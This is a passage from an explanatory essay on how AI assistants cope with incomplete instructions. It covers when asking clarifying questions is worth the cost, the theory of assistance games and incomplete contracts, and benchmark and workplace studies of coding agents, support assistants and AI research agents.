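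Here x is what the principal might want, P(x) is its probability, V(a, x) is the value of action *a* in that case, and c is the cost of asking, assuming that the answer reveals x. With the three versions of the report, an AI that doesn't know which kind of firm it is working for can expect 1.4 if it acts now and 2, before subtracting c, if it asks first. It should ask if c is less than 0.6. If it is already 95% sure that the firm belongs to the first group, it can expect 1.9 from choosing A without asking, so the question is worth only 0.1.

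Christiano described this calculation informally in 2018. An aligned assistant would weigh how much the decision matters, how sure it is and how annoying the question would be, and it could misjudge any of these. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) turned the calculation into a working method for language models. The model suggests several things the user might mean, scores how well each fits the conversation, simulates the user's answers to possible questions, and asks the best question only if its expected benefit outweighs the burden of asking. A question has no value if every answer would lead to the same action, however much uncertainty it removes. The method also accounts for the user's ability to correct the result. If the manager will read the draft anyway and can fix it in ten seconds, it may be better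 to write first, but the assistant should ask before writing a report that goes straight to the client.

With simulated users, this method satisfied more hidden preferences than a model specially trained to ask questions, and it used about a fifth as many questions. But it looks only one question ahead, and the researchers have not yet tested it with real people.

The theory has also made progress on larger problems. Earlier assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals. Laidlaw and colleagues trained an assistant to help people build houses in the video game Minecraft, where the goal could be any of more than 10⁴⁰⁰ designs. When the assistant built the walls too high and the human player removed one block, it inferred the right height and removed the other extra blocks itself. At the 2026 ICML machine learning conference, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues presented *Provably Optimal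 Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, which gives the first learning methods proven to be efficient when the same two players meet repeatedly.

### Questions the AI doesn't know to ask

Every possible house in that game is an arrangement of ten types of block on a small grid, so the assistant can represent anything the player might want, even when it is unsure which house that is. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) states the usual assumption that both players know from the start how likely each possible goal is. A newcomer to an office doesn't start with a list of the goals an employer might have, or know how likely each one is.

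Suppose the AI considers only two possibilities for the March report, that the television campaign belongs on page one or that web searches do. It will ask which is right if asking is little enough trouble. But the report covers every shop under both possibilities, so the AI calculates that asking whether to leave one out is worth nothing, and it won't ask if doing so is any trouble at all. In the earlier illustration, not knowing about the outlet shop cost the agency $4,000 a year on average.

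If a system gives the right answer zero probability at the start, more evidence won't correct the mistake. A system that learns by Bayes' rule multiplies the probability of each possibility by how well it predicts what happened, so a probability of zero stays at zero. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) makes the same point about robots that track their uncertainty. They reason about which hypothesis is correct but never about "whether any of the hypotheses are correct".

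One response is to watch for behaviour that none of the hypotheses explains well. If the manager deletes the outlet shop's row from a table, an AI that considers only length and layout may decide that she likes short tables, and start deleting other rows. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018) proposed that a robot should learn less from a correction it can't explain. Ideally, it would also identify what it had been missing. An AI that can talk can do this more easily, by asking the manager why she deleted the row. But it can ask only if somebody notices the mistake before the client does.

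A longer list of possibilities would also help. In Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' method, the language model generates the possibilities as it goes, so no designer has to foresee them. A model trained on text about many offices might well suggest that some clients want a shop left out, though that text wouldn't show that this client does. But in one test the method kept only five possibilities at a time, and an argument from two years ago might not be among them because many other possibilities are likelier.

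The AI could also allow for surprises without trying to guess what they are. In *Unintended Consequences* (2026), an agent estimates how likely each action is to produce something it can't explain and how much such a discovery would be worth. Say that one client in ten has an unwritten rule that would cost the agency $5,000 if someone broke it. An AI that knows nothing else about a new client should expect to lose $500. It could ask the manager what a newcomer usually gets wrong, which would take her five minutes to answer. If she remembers about 44% of such rules, the share of steps the surgeons remembered from their operation before prompting, asking would save $220 on average.

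This looks like the most promising answer, because the AI can learn the one-in-ten figure, though not this client's rule, from other clients. The agent in *Unintended Consequences* is less inquisitive, since it values discovering something new only when the familiar options look poor. It would not ask about a March report that seems perfectly good. *Knowing Isn't Understanding* (2026) argues that AI systems should raise questions that neither they nor their users have thought of, but should be very cautious about acting on them, since neither the systems nor their users yet have evidence that the questions matter.

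### How employment fills the gaps

Employers have always had to rely on people who don't have complete instructions. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares the objective that a designer gives an AI with a contract. A complete contract would state what the worker gets for every action in every circumstance. Real contracts never do, because people can't foresee everything, drafting is expensive, and courts can't check some of the things that matter. Sometimes the parties leave a gap on purpose, to fill when they know more. Even a simple agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas for $200 omits what should happen if a hurricane destroys the crop.

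The economics of contracts also suggests that feedback on easily measured results can draw effort away from other work. Teachers paid by their pupils' test scores will spend more time on test practice and less on creative problem-solving, which is harder to measure, so a fixed salary can work better. By the same logic, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that a designer should sometimes leave an easily measured result out of an AI's reward, or reward it only weakly. This is another way to deal with the neglected standards in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, and it doesn't require measuring them.

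Suppose a firm pays a worker for each box she carries across a room, and a vase is in her way. Her contract doesn't mention the vase, but she walks around it. Law and custom add unwritten terms to the contract, and she knows that if she breaks the vase she may have to pay for it, lose her job or feel ashamed. A robot rewarded only for each box it carries will knock the vase over.

No rule about vases could replace the judgement of a worker carrying boxes past one. If the boxes hold medical equipment that injured people urgently need, hardly anyone will mind a broken vase, unless it is sacred to the patients. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore think that an AI must be able to predict what a community would condemn, whatever its norms, and treat that as a reason against doing it. In 2018 this was still a research programme. Language models have since been trained on a great deal of text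 about what people blame and excuse each other for, so training on text probably fills gaps about general norms better than it fills other gaps.

General norms are enough to protect the vase, but they don't cover the agency's relationship with the furniture chain. Nobody outside the two firms has an opinion about the outlet shop, so a newcomer with excellent common sense would include it. But she also has habits for working among people who know more than she does. She reads last month's report before she changes anything, and she shows her first attempt to someone who knows the account before she sends it to a client. When a colleague reviews her draft of the March report, the outlet shop is removed. Public text describes these habits at length, and an AI can follow them without knowing which mistakes they will prevent.

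## How AI systems perform when instructions leave things out

Researchers have often put AI systems in the newcomer's position by giving them a job and withholding part of what they need to do it. Most of these jobs are programming tasks, because a computer can check whether a program works, while only the client can judge a client report. The tested models date mainly from 2024 to spring 2026, and the best models of December 2026 are stronger. The results therefore indicate which gaps are hard to fill more reliably than how well AI fills them today.

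### Guessing what nobody said

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, measured how often language models meet requirements they haven't been told about. They drew up 20 requirements for each of three jobs: explaining code, advising a traveller, and describing a product for an online shop. The requirements included things like starting with a summary or warning about the weather. Some came from instructions that AI companies and developers had published. A language model proposed others after considering what could go wrong or looking at weak answers. Three people then reviewed the list and kept any requirement that at least one of them thought important.

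Each set of instructions stated ten of the 20 requirements and left out the rest. The researchers rotated which ones were left out so they could compare how often a model met the same requirement with and without being told. They tested Llama 3.3, GPT-4o and o3-mini, which date from 2024 and early 2025. They counted a model as having guessed an unstated requirement if at least 98% of its answers met it.

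| Kind of unstated requirement | Share guessed |
|---|---|
| Format, such as a summary at the start | 70.7% |
| Already in developers' published instructions | 65.2% |
| All | 41.1% |
| Conditional | 22.9% |

Conditional requirements apply only in certain cases, such as reminding people about visas when they are going abroad. Of the requirements on the list, they are the most similar to leaving out one client's outlet shop. The models guessed fewer than a quarter of the conditional requirements.

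Even when a model meets an unstated requirement, it may not have guessed it. If half of the agency's clients want a summary and the other half hate them, a model that starts every answer with a summary will seem to have guessed perfectly for the first half, although it has inferred nothing about either. Yang and colleagues also looked for requirements that many developers would share and dropped those that were too specific. That would have excluded the outlet shop, so the 41% figure measures how well models know common expectations.

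Model updates also suggest that many of the successes come from a model's default behavior. When the instructions didn't ask for skimmable text, the August version of OpenAI's GPT-4o was 48% less likely to produce it than the May 2024 version. Across several such updates, compliance fell by more than 20% for 5.9% of unstated requirements, nearly twice the rate for stated ones. A firm that relies on a model's defaults may find that they change in the next version.

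Stating every requirement didn't fully solve the problem either. As the instructions grew from one requirement to 19, the models met them less reliably, by up to 19%. Newer models probably handle long instructions better. But the agency would still have to know which of its habits a stranger would get wrong, and Yang and colleagues found that developers were poor judges of this. Nearly two thirds of the requirements they wrote down were ones the models would have met anyway.

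### Asking someone who knows

A newcomer who can't guess what an employer wants can ask. In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI coding agents ask for missing information, using 500 real problem reports from 12 open-source software projects. The reports come from SWE-bench Verified, a well-known collection whose compilers had checked that each report contained enough information for a programmer to fix the problem. Vijayvargiya and colleagues had GPT-4o shorten every report into a vague summary, usually dropping the error messages and code samples.

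The agents then worked under three conditions. In the first, they had the full report. In the second, they had only the summary and could not ask questions. In the third, they had the summary and could ask questions of a simulated user, another copy of GPT-4o, which had the full report and answered only from it.

All six models did best with the full report and worst with the summary alone. Being able to ask questions increased the share of problems solved by up to 74%. When it could ask, Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025, reached 89% of the score it got with full reports. The older Claude Sonnet 3.5 reached about 80%, and Llama 3.1 reached 54%.

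However, the models achieved these results only when the researchers required them to ask questions. Without that requirement, they nearly always started work immediately, however little they had been told. In a separate test of whether models could tell a vague report from a complete one, only the two Claude Sonnet models did well, with 89% accuracy for the newer and 84% for the older. Most of these models seem to have had trouble noticing that anything was missing, which they must do before they can decide whether to ask.

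Some models also made poor use of the answers. Qwen 3 Coder solved 52% of the problems where it had learned which files needed changing, and 55% of those where it had not. It would ask the simulated user for the location, get it, and then search the code for the same files anyway.

The experiment was easier than office work in one respect, because the simulated user knew everything in the full report and never tired of questions. It was harder in another, because the summaries left out more technical detail than real incomplete reports usually do. It was also fairly easy to tell that information was missing. For example, a report that says a function "gives the wrong result" clearly omits what the result was. But the request for the March report looks complete, so a model that can spot a vague request may not detect that anything is missing from it.

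Some agents may also have needed less help because the problems and their solutions had been public for years, an advantage they would not have with a firm's private code. Vijayvargiya and colleagues noticed that Qwen 3 Coder sometimes filled in missing details from prior knowledge, and acknowledged that this may have raised some models' scores when they asked no questions.

*SWE-INTERACT* (June 2026) tests coding agents more realistically, with a simulated user modelled on records of real coding sessions. The user starts with an incomplete request, then reviews the agent's work and asks for changes, revealing more requirements until the agent has the whole task. The finished program has to pass the same tests as when an agent gets the full task at the start, so any difference in results must come from how the information arrives.

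The strongest models solved roughly half as many tasks this way. They seldom failed only because they had failed to get information from the user. More often, they introduced bugs, forgot something the user had said earlier, or damaged working code while responding to the latest comment. Patel similarly complained about losing the reasons for earlier decisions between sessions, but these agents lost track within a single session. Instructions for office work also usually arrive in stages, so an AI that asks good questions may still do badly on a report that the client changes repeatedly.

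Other researchers grade the questions an agent asks. *ClarEval* (2026) measures how many of the missing facts those questions uncover and how many turns the conversation takes. Its simulated user follows rules that the researchers wrote in advance from a list of what the task's author wanted. This makes the test repeatable, but someone has to know what is missing to write the list. Tests with a fixed script also don't allow for chance reminders, such as when a colleague at the agency is asked about table layout and adds, "Oh, and leave out the outlet shop."

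### Working code that a maintainer would refuse

All of these tests count a program as correct if it passes automated checks. Maintainers, the people who look after a real project, want more than that. METR, whose earlier experiment found that maintainers were many times faster than outside contractors, published a study in March 2026 of what maintainers will accept.

Four maintainers from three of the projects behind SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 AI-written patches, or proposed code changes, for 95 problems. The projects were scikit-learn, a machine learning library; Sphinx, which produces documentation; and pytest, a testing tool. The patches came from five models, the newest from September 2025: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. The maintainers decided whether they would accept each patch and explained why, without knowing whether a person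 or an AI had written it.

METR also slipped in 47 patches that people had written and the projects had originally accepted. The maintainers would have accepted only 68% of them. To allow for this, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% gets an adjusted score of 50%. After the adjustment, the maintainers' scores were still about 24 percentage points lower on average than the automated test scores, compared with 35 points before it. A maintainer who was equally strict with AI and human patches would have refused roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests.

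Maintainers approved only 68% of the human-written changes that their own projects had once accepted. This may be partly because the problems were old and the projects' standards had since changed, or because the automated checks maintainers normally rely on were switched off. Most of the refusals were also narrow, since maintainers rated the human patches as 90% of the way to acceptable on average. Still, some of what a newcomer has to learn seems to be the individual reviewer's taste, and an AI can learn a project's standard only as precisely as its maintainers agree on it.

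The reasons for refusal roughly separate bad work from unwelcome work. Some patches didn't fix the problem, and others fixed it but broke something else. Both are plainly errors, though a programmer who knew the project well might have avoided the second kind. The other large group was refused for poor code quality, which covers long-winded code and code that ignores the project's conventions. Violations of local standards that nobody told the AI about would appear mainly in this group.

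Even there, the problem is often not a lack of local knowledge. Long-winded code is unpopular nearly everywhere, and many open-source projects publish their conventions in contributor guides. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mainly in code quality, and GPT-5 was much weaker on it than the Anthropic models, although no model had been taught these three projects' preferences in particular. If better general training can raise code quality that much, a good part of it must be common across projects.

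METR does not conclude that the agents were incapable of satisfying a maintainer, because each had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human contributors normally revise their work after a review. METR thinks that better prompting could resolve many of the remaining problems, including breaches of a project's standards. That seems likely, because the maintainers explained their refusals in writing and could put the same points in the instructions. It is less certain that they would have thought of those points before seeing the bad patches, given how much surgeons leave out when they describe their own operations.

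The gap might be larger in a firm than in this study, for two reasons. METR asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests, though they would usually require them to be included. The changes were also small, with human patches averaging about 17 lines, which left little room to misjudge what the project wanted. METR also found that maintainer acceptance was improving 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but this result is uncertain. When METR counted only models that were the best available when released, the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.

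### Rules that the code doesn't state

A reviewer can see breaches of style, but a missing rule can also produce work that looks right to everyone until it fails. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied this in *PRAXIS*, using programming tasks from 25 real software projects, many of them tools for building AI systems. The agent had access to every file in the project and had to write one missing piece. A standard agent using DeepSeek-V3.2 completed 19.1% of the tasks.

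The researchers first checked whether the AI system was failing because it couldn't find the relevant code. They gave it the source code of every component the correct solution depends on, which raised its success rate by about a fifth, to roughly 23%. Then they had it explore the project and summarise the rules it found. Adding those summaries brought a relative improvement of only 4.8%.

In one task, an agent had to set up a search engine that finds documents relevant to a user's question, and its solution failed every test. Code elsewhere in the project puts every question into a fixed text template before converting it into numbers for the search. The documents have to go into the same template, or the numbers won't match properly, but no documentation or comment mentions this. The agent's code skipped this step and ran without any error, but its searches would have been worse. The agent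 also didn't register its language model in a shared directory where other parts of the program look for it, so those parts would have used a different model without warning.

The agent never looked for either rule, and nothing in its recorded reasoning suggests that it suspected a gap. Jiang and colleagues conclude that an agent without this sort of knowledge doesn't realize anything is missing, and so won't look for it. They describe only this case in detail, but say the other failures fit the pattern. The theory of asking predicts the same for an AI that has never considered the right possibility.

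They call these rules tacit knowledge, but by a narrower definition the rules are only unwritten. The developers could surely have stated them, and a patient reader could have worked out the first one by noticing what the code does to users' questions. The hard part is seeing, without being told, that two distant parts of a program are connected.

PRAXIS, the system the paper is named after, finds such rules by having the agent practise on functions that already exist in the project. It deletes a function's body, has the agent rewrite it, and runs the old and new versions on the same inputs. If the results differ, the agent revises its code for up to three rounds. If they still differ, PRAXIS shows it the original. The agent then writes a rule based on the differences, including when the rule applies, the evidence for it and a confidence level. PRAXIS stores the rule next to the relevant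 code and shows it whenever the agent opens that code later, without the agent having to request it. None of the practice functions appear in the final test.

| Agent and model | Tasks completed without PRAXIS | With PRAXIS |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHands, GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | 16.0% | 42.8% |
| OpenHands, Qwen3.6-Plus | 26.0% | 27.5% |
| OpenHands, DeepSeek-V3.2 | 19.1% | 32.1% |
| SWE-Agent, DeepSeek-V3.2 | 26.0% | 35.1% |

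GPT-5.5 gained the most, but it also started from the lowest score, which is odd because it was then one of the strongest models. It may have worked badly with this agent software for reasons unrelated to unwritten rules. The published percentages are consistent with a total of 131 tasks, so the smallest gain in the table is two tasks and the largest is 35.

Practice may matter less than the researchers suggest. When they replaced it with rules the agent extracted by reading the code, and kept the rest of the system, the success rate with DeepSeek-V3.2 was still 27.5%, which preserved about two thirds of the total gain. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from showing the agent the right rule at the right moment, including rules it could have found by reading, which is encouraging for firms that keep good records but rarely consult them.

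Two engineers sorted a sample of 75 extracted rules by type. Just over a third were business rules, which are requirements specific to the project's purpose. Another 47% concerned how to use particular components or the assumptions built into one part of the program about another. About 4% fell outside the main categories, and most of those were matters of style. The business rules are closest to knowledge of intent, while the rest are mainly know-how about a particular piece of software.

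The agency could let an AI practise in the same way by hiding the February report, having the AI write one from the same data, and letting it compare the two. The AI would include the outlet shop, see that the real report did not, and write down a rule to leave it out. This is the first method described here that might uncover that rule without anyone mentioning it or the AI suspecting it.

Reports are harder to compare than programs. An AI can check whether two versions of a function give the same result, but two good reports can differ in many harmless ways, and the AI would have to decide which differences matter. Old reports also contain mistakes, which an AI practicing on them would learn along with everything else.

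PRAXIS has a further weakness that would matter more in an office. When it discovers the same rule several times, it combines the confidence scores with the formula

1 − (1 − c₁)(1 − c₂)…(1 − cₙ),

where each c is the confidence from one discovery. Two discoveries at 0.7 give 0.91, and three give 0.973. This is right if the discoveries are independent. Monthly reports copied from one another are not, and the formula would make the AI almost certain of a rule that began as a single slip.

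### Learning from the people who do the work

The strongest evidence that AI can pick up know-how in a real workplace comes from customer support. *Generative AI at Work*, a 2025 journal article by Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond, studied 5,172 support agents at a business software company. The company introduced an AI assistant to different agents at different times, mostly around the winter of 2020 to 2021, so the researchers could compare agents who had it with those still waiting. The assistant suggested replies during customer chats. Its developers had trained it on past conversations, with information about which ones had gone well, so that it would favour replies like those of the best agents.

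Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more problems per hour on average. Less experienced and less skilled agents gained the most. The best and most experienced agents became slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell a little. In the earlier version of the study, agents with two months' experience and the assistant did as well as agents with more than six months' experience and no assistant. The system seems to have extracted some of good agents' knowledge from their conversations and passed it on to beginners, without anyone writing a manual.

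This happened with a language model several generations old, which is strong evidence that AI can learn unwritten know-how from records. But customer support is close to an ideal case for this kind of learning. Every conversation leaves a transcript, customers bring the same problems repeatedly, and it is usually clear whether the problem went away. A person also read every suggestion before it reached the customer and could ignore a bad one. Everybody already knew what a good result was, as in the sales office where colleagues shared their methods over lunch, so the study shows little about whether AI can learn what a principal wants.

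Interviewing employees might uncover knowledge that never gets into a transcript, but the evidence for this comes from simulations. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Tacit Knowledge Discovery in Organizational Contexts* reports 864 of them, with GPT-4o mini playing both the interviewer and every employee. The study's 94.9% recall is the share of simulations (820 of 864) in which the final description mentioned every column of the database table. This is less impressive than it sounds, because the interviewer had the column names before it spoke to anyone and only had to avoid losing them.

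Other measures in the study are more informative. An AI judge compared the final descriptions with the originals and gave them 4.4 out of 5 for faithfulness but only 2.7 for coherence. The interviewer rated its own descriptions at 7.4 out of 10, and lowered that to 6.7 when it could see the original. An interviewer that overrates its descriptions will stop asking questions too early.

The simulations give some idea of how much the method might bother employees. The interviewer contacted employees about nine times on average in companies of 20 people and 36 times in companies of 200, often returning to the same person. It needed more than twice as many contacts when employees had no informal ties outside the official hierarchy as when they had plenty, because fewer people knew anything useful or could point to someone who did. The researchers' company, Kunumi, has begun trying the system on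 its own staff and reports a preliminary impression of better documentation.

A third approach collects experts' corrections as they work. In *The Digital Apprentice*, Weber and Taneja (2026) describe a system that their company, Pheo, is developing for professionals such as coaches and advisers. Each time the professional changes a draft, the system stores the rejected and corrected versions as a pair. It looks up relevant pairs when a similar request comes in, and may eventually use them to train the model further. Using one person's corrections addresses the problem of pooling many people's preferences, and keeping those corrections on file addresses the loss of memory between sessions.

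The system gains independence one skill at a time. It tracks the correction rate, the share of reviewed drafts that needed correcting. The system moves up a level only if this rate is lower than it was three review periods earlier and below a fixed limit, and a person approves the promotion. Suppose the agency's manager reviews 40 draft reports in each period and corrects 12 in the first and two in the fourth. The rate has dropped from 30% to 5%, so if the limit is 10%, she can let the AI do more on its own.

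A falling correction rate might also mean that she has stopped reading carefully, so Weber and Taneja recommend occasional checks on the reviewer. Such checks would not catch a second problem, that she can correct only what she notices. If the clients have had no arguments lately, the correction rate may fall to zero before any of the rules for preventing arguments have come up.

In Weber and Taneja's test, an AI judge scored answers to 40 to 60 requests per condition on a scale from 0 to 1. Answers averaged 0.72 when the system could only search a professional's published material, and 0.96 after it had turned that material into an explicit account of the person's method and style. However, the same setup process produced both that account and the six qualities the judge scored, which makes a high score easier to get. When the requests moved to an unfamiliar topic, the answers still sounded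 like the professional but scored only 0.77 for giving a clear and realistic next step, so the system had apparently learned the person's manner better than their judgement. Combining several draft answers raised that score to 0.91. The test did not take place in a real workplace or measure whether stored corrections help.

They also concede that any set of observed decisions fits many different accounts of how the expert thinks, a point similar to Armstrong and Mindermann's. They limit themselves to work done in text, where they think the range of possible accounts is narrow enough to learn something useful.

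### Agents at work inside OpenAI

The most recent figures from a real workplace come from OpenAI, whose researchers now hand much of their work to AI agents. They know the projects, and the agents work on the company's own code. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, includes estimates of how often the agents finish a task without anyone stepping in. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives these numbers:

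| Tasks delegated to agents | Period | Finished without human intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Would take a person 2 to 4 hours | March 2026 | 23% |
| Would take a person 2 to 4 hours | October 2026 | 46% |
| Would take a person 4 to 8 hours | March 2026 | 13% |
| Would take a person 4 to 8 hours | October 2026 | 35% |
| Watching training runs for problems | August to October 2026 | 79% |
| Writing code that runs and serves models | August to October 2026 | 25% |

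These rates can't establish that missing context caused the failures. Neither EconoTimes nor The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) mentions it as a cause when reporting the findings. According to The Rundown AI, researchers OpenAI interviewed complained about the agents' research judgement and about "AI slop", meaning careless output in bulk. Poor judgement could come from not knowing what a team cares about or from being bad at research. The difference between 79% and 25% could arise because writing code that serves models depends on more unwritten rules than watching a training run does, or just because it is harder.

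Failures may also be rarer in these figures than if agents took over whole jobs, because people choose what to delegate. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* describes OpenAI's "automated research intern", a goal the company announced reaching in September 2026, as a system for well-defined research tasks under human direction. The work of defining a task well is largely writing down what a stranger would not know.

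OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents, so the rise since March may not be due only to better agents. As a made-up example, suppose that in March half of the tasks were clearly defined and agents finished 40% of them, while the other half were vague and agents finished 6%. The overall rate would be 23%. If researchers then delegated mostly clear tasks, so that these made up 90% of the total, the rate would rise to nearly 37% with the same agents.

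One measure Anthropic uses comes closer to testing how AI handles incomplete instructions. According to The Rundown AI, the company estimates that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from a broad prompt, under human supervision. The exact figure is uncertain because the estimate relies partly on Claude's own ratings. Still, broad prompts leave much unsaid, and a rise of that size would be hard to explain if the agents usually failed without detailed instructions.

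AI systems working at an AI company can find much of the missing detail in its code, experiment logs and chat, because such companies record more of their work than most firms do. The supervisor supplies some of the rest. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude found the fault in a broken data pipeline, fixed it and tested the fix, then asked an engineer whether to put it into use, so it didn't need to know why the engineer might refuse.
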